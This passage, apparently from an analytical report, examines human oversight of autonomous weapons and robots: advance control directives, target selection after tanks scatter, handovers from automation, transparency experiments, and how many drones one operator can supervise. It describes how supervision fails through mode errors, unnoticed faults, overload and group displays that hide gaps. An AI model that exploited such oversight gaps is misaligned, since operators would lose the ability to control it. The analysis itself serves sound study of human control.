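Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks whether a commander can be responsible for what a machine does when nobody can intervene. She proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" for a machine that will act too fast for people to follow or too slowly to hold their attention. She models it on the advance care directives that patients have written since the 1970s to state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

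A commander would prepare the directive over a long period, going through the machine's decisions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow the simulation down for a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speed it up for an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks. At 240 times normal speed, the ten days in the strait would take an hour. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also require the machine to keep records for later review.

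Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, there should be a directive that sets out the justification and allows others to examine it. She does not claim that such a directive makes the weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples include robots that look for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

There is a good case for deciding early. The supervisor with a seven-second window has no time to reflect, whereas a commander with three weeks can compare options, consult a lawyer and change her mind. People also accept responsibility for delayed results in ordinary life. Devitt gives the example of a gardener who feels responsible for a harvest six months after planting.

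The medical record is less encouraging, as Devitt acknowledges, citing a review by Morrison that found extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to produce the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and the conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt answers that machines differ from patients because designers can restrict them to a few functions and because they will not change their minds about the agreement.

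This answer deals with only part of the problem. Directives can fail because a patient changes her mind, but also because the situation differs from the one she imagined, and a machine that sticks to its orders makes that second problem worse. The analogy is also incomplete, because when a patient's directive does not fit, a doctor and a relative are at the bedside to work out what she would have wanted. Nobody is on the patrol boat to do this for the commander, so the software that carries out the directive must also interpret it.

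Unforeseen encounters also become more likely as the total number of encounters grows. Suppose each of the six boats meets 20 vessels a day, which makes 1,200 encounters in ten days. If the planners have foreseen 99% of them, 12 are unforeseen. The directive needs a default for those 12, such as keeping clear and sending a report, but the default works only if the software can detect that an encounter calls for it. The burning fishing boat fits the ordinary rule for an unidentified vessel on a steady course, so the software would not treat it as an exception.

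A commander's advance judgement can therefore cover a later event if the commander could describe that kind of event and the machine can recognise it. A torpedo sent against one warship in an empty sea comes close to meeting both conditions, but a patrol through a busy strait does not, even if it is unarmed. Devitt raises almost the same difficulty when she asks whether an autonomous vessel on a secret mission should reveal itself to help a stranded boat. She holds that commanders must answer for what their machines fail to do as well as for what they do, which at least gives commanders a reason to consider the question before departure.

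### Ten tanks, twenty minutes later

Just Security describes a case in which the commander did make a specific decision, but the situation changed before the drones arrived. Aerial reconnaissance finds a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. The US directive lists such a formation as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. When the drones arrive 20 minutes after the sighting, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may search for them one by one.

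At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose the formation had ten tanks, and four others that the commander never saw are in the same circle. If ten drones each pick a different tank at random, about three will hit a tank that nobody selected. Those tanks might be enemy tanks and lawful targets, but they might also be captured vehicles that the brigade's own side is driving, or tanks whose crews are trying to surrender.

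One argument for letting the swarm continue is that the commander chose the ten tanks themselves, not their formation, so they are still her chosen targets after they drive apart. A second, military argument is that if scattering were enough to call off an attack, enemies would learn to scatter.

The first argument holds only if the drones can still identify the tanks she chose. If a scout drone has followed each tank since the sighting, they can, and they are attacking targets that a person selected. If nothing has followed the tanks, the drones have only a description, such as "tanks of this model in this area", and have to search for whatever matches it. According to Just Security, the directive is unclear here, but such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement. That seems the better reading, because limiting the search area reduces the number of possible mistakes but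 does not identify the tanks she chose.

The brigade can settle the matter before launch. Its order could tell the drones to attack only tanks that a sensor has followed without a break, and to return or land harmlessly if there are none. Or the commander could openly authorise attacks on any tank of that model within five kilometres for the next half hour. This would be an order to an autonomous weapon under the American definition, with the stricter review that may follow. The worst order is one that says "destroy the formation" and leaves software to decide what that means once the formation has gone. (Who would then be answerable for an unlawful attack is a legal question that Just Security regards as unsettled.)

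### Harpy, the V2U and the Kargu-2

Some weapons have no particular target at launch. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar signals and destroys the transmitters. Its users decide where to send it and what kind of signal it should look for, and the drone finds the individual radar. Just Security considers the Harpy arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's technical definition.

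A Harpy needs little intelligence to do this, because it can find a radar by its transmissions. The planner can describe the target precisely and the machine can recognise it, which makes this a favourable case in Devitt's terms. But the signal doesn't show what is next to the radar. An enemy who can imitate the signal can also choose what the drone hits, and Brutzman and colleagues built this trick into their hospital-ship mission.

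Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition whose sensors and software let it work where jamming blocks radio control. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. If so, its software has the harder task of recognising objects that do not give away their own position and that crews try to hide. As the country under attack, Ukraine has a reason to stress the danger, but it also has better access to the evidence than most. It is unclear from the description and the drone's capabilities how often Russian crews let it choose its own targets.

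The Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, is the most disputed of these weapons. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using it to hunt supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had operated as a fully autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that an operator is meant to carry out the whole of each precision strike.

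The lack of a link does not show whether the operator or the drone chose the target. A drone that has lost contact may be pursuing a lorry that its operator had already picked out, as earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could, or it may be looking for any lorry that resembles its stored images. Observers on the ground could not tell these cases apart from the explosion. STM's statement does not settle the question either, since it describes how the company intends people to use the drone, and the forces in Libya may have used it differently.

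Even accounts from the same side can give very different impressions of who chose the targets. On 8 January 2026, in a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, an American leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The two statements may be compatible if the leader drone only located targets that the operator had already designated.

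For the Swarm Forge drones, a copy of the order would probably show which account is closer to the truth. The records that Devitt wants a machine to keep would do the same for a real attack, if they survive it. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it hits the target, so the only dependable copy of its orders is the one kept by the people who launched it.

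## Handing tasks to the machine and taking them back

People assign functions to the machine in the mission order before it leaves, but they also hand over functions during the mission and take them back. An operator on the strait might steer a patrol boat out of harbour, let its software navigate in open water, and take the helm again when a ferry moves unexpectedly. She can give up the steering with one command, but resuming it takes longer because she must first find out what the boat has been doing.

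### What the operator gains and loses

While the operator steers, she has to watch the traffic, check the chart and notice how the boat responds, so steering keeps her informed. Once the software steers, she has time for other jobs, such as checking the labels on contacts. She still has to make sure the boat is on a sensible course, but her other jobs don't require her to watch it.

She is losing what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is around her, understanding it and being able to foresee what happens next. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* discusses this together with the loss of manual skill, since either can cause trouble when an operator has to take over after a breakdown. Practice can restore skill, but even an excellent helmsman doesn't know where the ferry is after looking at another screen for 20 minutes.

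In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over a task when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and varied how much control participants kept. When the system failed, participants had to make the decisions themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

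Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. An operator who reads a finished route doesn't have to relate the facts to one another, as she would if she worked out the route herself. If they are right, putting more data on her screen may not help much, because she can have all the facts in front of her without having thought about them.

### Higher trees fall harder

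In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected a "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe it as a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

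The team ranked the conditions in each experiment and used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently the results rose or fell as automation increased. A tau of +1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
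| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. The figures were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. On the strait, the first kind of software would label a vessel and leave the operator to set the course, while the second would set the course too. An operator who still has to choose the course needs to understand the situation, and she needs that same understanding if the software fails.

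The −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, so it is less reliable than it looks. Tau also measures consistency rather than size, so a navy cannot use the analysis to estimate how much worse its operators would do. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

Even a clear trade-off can be worth accepting. Suppose automatic steering saves an operator 20 minutes on every watch, but once in 500 watches it fails and she takes a minute longer to recover than if she had been steering. Over those 500 watches, the navy gains about 167 hours of work in exchange for a one-minute delay. This is well worth accepting in open water, but not just in front of a ferry, where the delay could cause a collision.

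Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the effect exists outside the laboratory. They studied expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, where software guided the crews through procedures. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and on one measure their awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues replied that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the software kept working. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings did show signs of the effect.

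The reply is persuasive about this experiment, but it does not show that the effect holds for professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. The two results may also be compatible, since good software could well help an operator when a ferry loses its engine but leave her worse off when the software itself stops working.

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Having operators carry out part of the task, as well as make some of the decisions, may therefore help them recover.

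### Sixty seconds at 20 knots

Suppose one of the patrol boats is steering itself across a ferry lane at 20 knots when its radar fails, and the operator has to take the helm. A reasonably quick handover might go as follows.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The software detects that the radar has stopped working | 5 |
| **Alert** | A sound and a message reach the operator, who turns to the right screen | 8 |
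| **Rebuilding awareness** | She finds the boat's position, the nearby traffic and the course it was about to take | 37 |
| **Transfer of authority** | She takes the helm and the software stops steering | 5 |
| **Confirmation** | The boat reports the change, and she sees it respond to her | 5 |

In those 60 seconds the boat travels 617 metres. If a ferry is 400 metres ahead, even a perfect handover ends too late. The designers could have the boat slow to 5 knots as soon as it detects the fault, which cuts the distance to about 193 metres if it slows immediately. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot slow down like this, so its software has to keep it flying safely until somebody is ready to take over.

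Some faults never trigger a handover. Software can easily detect a dead radar, but if it mistakes a ferry for a patch of rain, it sends no alert. Warning systems can also fail, as one did in 1987 when a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, used the accident in its teaching slides on the problems of automation.

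A specific message can shorten the longest step. An operator who reads "Boat 4: radar lost, ferry 900 metres ahead, take the helm within 90 seconds" knows where to start and doesn't have to search six screens, as she would if she saw only a flashing red light. A replay of the last minute would also help, because a still picture does not show which way the traffic is moving.

During the transfer, exactly one party should be steering. If the software stops steering when it sends the alert, nobody is steering for 45 seconds. If it keeps steering after she has taken the helm, it may correct her turns as though they were errors. Pilots in two-seat aircraft deal with this by saying aloud who has control and having the other pilot repeat it. The boat's report serves the same purpose.

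Giving the helm back to the software can also go wrong. Suppose the operator steers two miles south to avoid a wreck and then switches automatic steering back on. If the software still has the old route, the boat turns north again, towards the wreck. The operator needs to see the course the software will follow before she switches it on.

### Who decides when control moves

With fixed allocation, the designers decide in advance which functions the person performs and which the machine does. Everyone can learn the arrangement, so nobody has to wonder who is steering. But an operator who can easily check every label on a quiet night may be overwhelmed on a busy one, and a fixed arrangement gives her the same tasks on both.

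*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes two ways of reallocating tasks between person and machine during a mission. In adjustable autonomy, the person decides when to delegate, for example by calling a ready-made play for the software to carry out. She knows about the change because she made it, but delegating is itself a task, and she has the least time for it when she most needs help.

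In adaptive automation, the software takes over a task when it detects an emergency or signs that the operator is overloaded, and hands it back when conditions return to normal. The operator gets help without having to ask, but the change comes at her busiest moment. A badly chosen threshold can make this disruption worse. For example, if the software starts labelling contacts when there are ten and hands the job back when there are nine, a single fishing boat drifting in and out of range can move the job back and forth all evening. Waiting until there are five before handing it back would prevent most of this switching.

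Barnes and colleagues say that the operator keeps control of adaptive systems through a "contract" made before the mission, which sets out whose decision takes precedence and when. Authority can also shift at a set time. In one missile-defence arrangement they describe, the operator can override the system until a critical moment, after which it fires automatically. The operator has to know this deadline because the handover happens even if she does nothing.

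*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes two experiments at the University of Central Florida that tested such divisions of work. In a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city, people controlling a robot by hand correctly detected possible targets and stopped the robot 37% of the time. Full automation did so 67% of the time, and a mixed arrangement, in which the software detected objects and chose the response while the person identified the objects, did so 58% of the time. The mixed arrangement did best at the later steps of identifying the object and choosing a response, unless the person's workload was high.

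The other experiment simulated a robot whose path pedestrians might cross. The software chose a response under the rules of engagement and was right either 90% or 60% of the time, depending on the condition. Participants who could override it did better overall than those who had to approve each response, and better than the software alone. When the software was usually right, those who had to approve its responses tended to wrongly second-guess it. Participants trusted the approval arrangement more than full autonomy, although they performed worse with it.

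This is a reason not to judge an arrangement by how safe it feels to the person using it. But the experimenters wrote the rules that determined which answers were correct, and nobody died as a result of a mistake.

### Whose turn is it to steer?

An operator can understand the traffic around her boat and still give the wrong command because she is mistaken about which mode the boat is in. Suppose one dial on her console sets the boat's speed when she is steering, and its distance from another vessel when the software is shadowing that vessel. She sees the boat getting close to a trawler and turns the dial down from 3 to 1 to slow the boat. But the boat is in shadowing mode, so it moves from three miles away from the trawler to one.

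Flight management computers made airliners' navigation far more accurate, but SA Technologies notes that they also introduced potentially catastrophic errors, including mode errors. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers without realising that they would then fire made a similar mistake.

Delegating each function separately gives the navy finer control but makes such mistakes more likely. If navigation, searching, labelling and firing can each be human-controlled, supervised or instructed, one boat has 81 possible combinations. A navy could allow only four or five of them, name each one, and always show the name of the one in use on the screen. It could also make each control do the same thing in every mode, even if this requires a second dial.

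Even when everyone agrees on the mode, they may disagree about who is in charge. A commander at sea might order a boat to leave a trawler alone while an operator ashore orders it to follow the trawler. The boat could obey the latest order, the most senior person or whoever formally holds control. Any of these rules might work, but the people giving orders need to know which one applies and to be told at once if the boat rejects a command.

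### Showing the plan, the reasons and the doubts

Designers often try to prevent these problems by making machines observable, predictable and directable. A patrol boat is observable if the operator can see what it is doing and in which mode, predictable if she can tell what it will do next, and directable if she can change what it does in time. A machine can have some of these qualities without the others. A homing missile is quite predictable after launch, but its crew may have no way to redirect it. A boat that sends excellent video and responds to every command can still surprise its operator if her screen doesn't show where it will turn next.

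Army researchers have tested how much a machine should show about its decisions. Their model has three levels of information: what the machine is doing and plans to do, its reasons, and the outcome it expects, which may include how uncertain it is. They tried it in a simplified simulation of defending a coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. For each of 24 missions, the software offered two plans, A and B, and recommended A. Plan A was correct in 63% of the missions and B in the rest, and participants also received outside information that supported the correct plan.

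Each participant did eight missions at each level. According to Barnes and colleagues, performance improved as the software showed more information. When it showed its reasons, participants were less likely to accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one. Their trust in the software rose when they could also see the expected outcomes. The extra information did not increase their workload or slow them down, although earlier research had found such effects.

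A follow-up experiment separated the uncertainty from the expected outcomes. Showing the uncertainty made participants more accurate, especially when they had to reject the recommendation, but did not significantly raise their trust. This is arguably the better result for a military system, because a person who sees that the software is unsure should check it more carefully and may reasonably trust it less.

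The results were less clear with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Showing the robot's reasons increased trust. In a later experiment, showing its predictions improved both trust and awareness, but also showing its uncertainty brought no further improvement. In simulated convoys, short explanations of suggested route changes made operators less likely to rely on the software wrongly, while unnecessary detail made them perform worse. Designers therefore cannot assume that operators should see everything the software could show.

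Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, give another reason for caution. They found that transparency helped when automation controlled individual components, but they could not reproduce the benefit when automation took over whole procedures, which is closer to what a robot does on a mission. In the Army's base-defence experiments, people chose between plans while the software was still running. The results show that explanations can help someone decide whether to accept a plan, but they don't show that she could take over a boat whose software has just failed.

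### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is testing handovers in flight with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. The fighter pilots would direct the jets while flying their own aircraft.

In July 2026, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The modification automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI and can move between human and AI control with one switch. The transfer is almost instant and leaves little doubt about who is flying. The pilot also feels every manoeuvre and can look outside, which should make it easier to keep up with what the aircraft is doing. But a pilot who has lost track of the situation will not regain awareness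 just by taking control.

A fighter pilot who directs a separate, uncrewed jet has less to work with. Crewed fighters first flew beside the new uncrewed aircraft in the summer of 2026, but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The pilot gave high-level tactical directives, and the jet's software flew the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. The playbook method of giving orders is based on the same comparison.

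The pilot had thus delegated the flying and the details of each task, but still chose what the jet should do. To take a task back, the pilot would most naturally send another directive, such as "break off", since someone flying an F-22 can hardly steer a second aircraft by hand. If a full handover took 60 seconds, as on the patrol boat, a jet flying at 250 metres a second would travel 15 kilometres in that time. A short command to stop an attack is far more realistic, provided the software obeys it at every stage and confirms that it has.

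Other tests have delegated more of the work to the machine. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril stressed that the YFQ-44A was piloted semi-autonomously on its first flight. Here "semi-autonomously" describes how the jet flew, not the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, which depends on who selects the targets. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Shield AI software had flown such aircraft in formation and carried out tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range. At those distances a pilot has to judge the wingman's behaviour almost entirely from a display, so what the display shows about the wingman's planned actions matters a good deal.

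The aircraft can also carry real weapons. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported on 2 December that the YFQ-42, the other new jet, had launched an air-to-air missile in a test. The launch shows the aircraft can release the missile safely. To judge how much control the pilot had, one would also need to know who selected the target, who authorised the release, and how late the pilot could have cancelled it.

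## How many machines one person can oversee

The F-22 pilot directed only one uncrewed jet, but armed forces that are short of operators want each operator to direct many machines at once. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can oversee effectively. It depends mainly on how often the machines need help and how long the help takes.

### Neglect time and interaction time

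Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard or give it a new task. Suppose a patrol boat runs well for nine minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's attention. In the nine minutes when that boat doesn't need her, she can spend a minute on each of nine others. Counting the first boat, she can oversee ten:

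**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10**

Olsen and Wood proposed an early version of this formula in *Fan-out* and described how to measure its terms. Designers can raise the number of boats one operator oversees by letting each boat run unattended for longer or by shortening each intervention. If the boat could run for 19 minutes, the operator could oversee 20 boats. If she instead needed only 30 seconds for each intervention, she could oversee 19.

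Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that the formula assumes the machines request help one at a time, and that the operator responds at once and always turns to the machine that needs her.

She also has to know how long each machine can be left. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. If a boat can manage alone for nine minutes but the operator thinks it needs her after four, she checks it too often and can oversee only five boats. If she thinks it can run for 15 minutes, she may take on 16 boats, but each will perform badly for six minutes out of every 16. In the study's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out.

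### The cost of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for help:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each boat waits two minutes for the operator's attention, she can oversee 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4 boats instead of 10. A boat may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it has a problem. It also waits while she works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that time as part of the interaction.

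They measured these delays with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, the next showed it as a timeline, and another also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds.

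On average, participants took 82 seconds to deal with a problem once they turned to it. Drones in a queue waited 35 seconds, but drones whose problems had gone unnoticed waited 264 seconds. Typically, a participant had forgotten to fire and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a danger area. In the harder sessions, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of the total waiting time.

When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays in the formula, the estimated fan-out fell by 36% with the most automated version and by up to 67% with the others. The software that suggested changes did surprisingly badly. Participants became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods and lost track of what the drones were doing at the time.

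The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. A more serious problem with the formula is that waiting time depends on the number of machines. Everyone in the experiment had four drones, and the queues would probably have been longer with ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit, and it is safer to use it that way than to decide control room staffing with it.

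### Six boats and one jammer

Average workload is least useful as a guide when many machines need help at once. Suppose one operator supervises six patrol boats, and each needs a minute of her time in every ten. She is busy 60% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time, so her average workload looks acceptable.

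At two in the morning, a jammer blocks satellite navigation across the strait, but the boats' link to the control room still works. The operator has to work out each boat's position by comparing its radar picture with the chart, which takes four minutes. A boat can continue safely for ten minutes without a position fix, but after that it may stray into the shipping lane.

| Boat | She starts after | She finishes after | Result |
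|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | 4 minutes | In time |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | In time |
| 3 | 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 minutes late |
| 4 | 12 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes late |
| 5 | 16 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes late |
| 6 | 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 14 minutes late |

The navy would need three operators to reach every boat in time. But the 24 minutes of work are only 1/600 of a ten-day patrol, so they hardly change the average interaction time, and the formula still gives ten boats per operator.

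If each boat needed help a tenth of the time and the boats' problems were unrelated, all six would need help at once only one-millionth of the time. But jamming, storms and software faults can affect several boats together. Barnes and colleagues therefore think that neglect and interaction times are useful only if supervisors can predict when machines will need attention, which they often cannot do in combat.

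A group command would help more than a faster operator. The operator could stop all six boats with one message and then establish their positions in any order, although a stationary boat might be in the path of a ferry. The planner could also set the response in advance. Under the mission order for the ten-day patrol, boats that lose their position return to harbour. The operator then doesn't have to deal with them one at a time, but the strait is left unwatched and the boats would have to find their way home without satellite navigation.

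### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known attempt to have one person oversee far more than ten machines is OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on US Army bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) firmly conclude that one person can. They belonged to one of the two teams that built complete swarms, and their evidence comes from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

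The commander stood in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. The robots had to survey buildings, find a high-value target and deal with mock enemies and explosives. Printed tags, like large barcodes, stood in for all of these. A robot could "neutralise" an enemy by radio if it got close enough, and the enemy could do the same to the robot.

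The team wrote mission plans beforehand and tested them in simulation. During the mission, the commander started each phase of the plan and ordered extra tactics, such as surveying a particular building. Software usually chose which robots to send. The robots planned their own routes, avoided obstacles, read the tags and replaced those with low batteries. Oregon State University quotes Adams as saying the commanders did not drive individual vehicles because "a single human can't do that".

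To measure workload, the researchers recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these data to estimate workload on a scale up to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable workload estimates were in the overload range, which is about 3%, or 31 minutes out of 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) When important visitors came to watch, the commander had to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates during the 35-minute display showed overload. After the visitors left, the figure was below 5%.

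The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when only two drones had taken off. The mobile network connecting the robots kept failing, and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. At another time, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander recalled. As with the jammer in the strait, a fault that affected every machine at once was harder for the commander to handle than a large number of working machines.

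The results are impressive, but "one person and 100 robots" needs qualification. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in 35 minutes, and the total for the shift reached 103 only after the team added simulated ones. They were not all active together, since the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on commands, and a colleague sometimes told the commander which tactics to order. These results do not show that the navy could replace a hundred crews with one person.

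The workload figures were also partly estimated. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the figure for visual workload from a model of a different task, although watching the display was probably a large part of the job. The noise meter kept failing, and they filled the gaps with values based on its good readings. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for hours every week, so a newly trained soldier might have found the job much harder.

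The study measured how hard the commanders worked but not how well the swarm performed. The robots' cameras could easily recognise the tags, and Adams and colleagues accept that a system that had to identify real people and objects might make more mistakes and give the commander more to check.

### A software agent in the middle

The US Army's RoboLeader experiments tested a different way to reduce the number of machines that need a person's attention. RoboLeader is a software agent that monitors a group of robots, proposes changes to their plans and makes those changes only with the operator's permission. The operator deals mainly with the agent rather than with each robot.

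Barnes and colleagues describe three early simulation experiments. In the first, participants rerouted up to eight robots around unexpected obstacles faster with RoboLeader than by hand.

In the next experiment, RoboLeader was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and its errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly missed problems. Participants searched the robots' camera pictures better with the version prone to false alarms, probably because they could check each alarm with a glance at the map. Participants whose version mostly missed problems had to keep checking the map themselves, so they knew it better but paid less attention to the pictures. Earlier research had suggested that false alarms do more harm than missed problems because people stop believing the warnings.

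In the third experiment, four robots had to trap a moving vehicle. The solution was correct 86% of the time when RoboLeader did everything, and 96% when the participant chose where the robots should end up and RoboLeader worked out how to trap the vehicle. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the combination works better.

RoboLeader can considerably shorten the time robots wait for an operator. If an operator needs a minute to reroute each of eight robots, the last one gets its new route after eight minutes. If she instead needs two minutes to check RoboLeader's plan for the whole group, all eight get their routes after two. But a mistake she overlooks in that plan may send all eight the wrong way.

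Barnes and colleagues suggest that larger groups of machines could have several layers, with local agents reporting to a senior agent and the senior agent reporting to a person. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but the agents at each layer would have to select what to pass on and what to leave out.

### Ratios in Ukraine and in American tests

Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it has a strong reason to raise the number of drones per operator. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns a single pilot to a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower.

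Cargo delivery is another early use of one person overseeing several machines. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of drones. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its deliveries within a month.

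The timing of take-offs probably matters a good deal. Suppose each drone flies alone for 17 minutes and then needs three minutes of manual control. The basic formula gives 6.7, so one operator can handle six drones if they arrive at least three minutes apart. If all six arrived together, the last would have to hover for 15 minutes, which might drain its battery and would give the enemy plenty of time to shoot at it.

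Public reports of recent American tests describe small numbers of machines, such as the four drones of Swarm Forge and the single uncrewed jet overseen by an F-22 pilot. This fits Steckler's judgement that drones still need a lot of their pilots' attention, although tests that the Pentagon has not publicised may have used more machines.

| Source | Machines for one person | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
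| Cummings and Mitchell | 4 simulated drones | Measured delays, with 12 participants |
| Barnes and colleagues on RoboLeader | Up to 8 simulated robots | Measured performance in experiments |
| Adams and colleagues on OFFSET | About 100 real and simulated robots during a shift | Estimated workload of two of the system's developers |
| Mukhina on Lasar's Group | 5 bomber drones | Press report on one unit |
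| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | A group of cargo drones | Official claim about one battalion's deliveries |

The Ukrainian cases are useful because they come from a real war, with jamming and enemy fire. But a battalion's deliveries could also double because it got more drones or better weather. A convincing test would compare similar crews with and without the software and measure the cargo delivered, the drones lost and how often an operator noticed a problem too late.

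The word "swarm" adds to the confusion. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words of the war and notes that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. An attack by a hundred drones that each follow a programmed route doesn't show how many machines one person can supervise, because nobody has to supervise them in flight.

### What a group display hides

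A person overseeing five machines can look at each in turn, but with a hundred she has to supervise the group as a whole. She checks whether it is achieving its goal and staying within its boundaries, and deals with the exceptions the software reports. This lets one person oversee a large group, but it can hide errors that would be obvious to someone watching a single machine.

An average can hide a gap in coverage. If the screen for the strait shows that the six boats are covering 83% of the area, each may be covering most of its sector, or five may be covering theirs completely while the sixth has broken down and left its sector open to smugglers.

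A display's count of robots can also include machines that are doing nothing useful. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) studied how robots leaving a crowded launch area blocked one another and could not complete their tasks. In the exercise at Fort Campbell, some real robots never carried out the tactics the software had assigned to them. A commander who saw only the number of assigned robots would have overestimated how much of the town was under observation.

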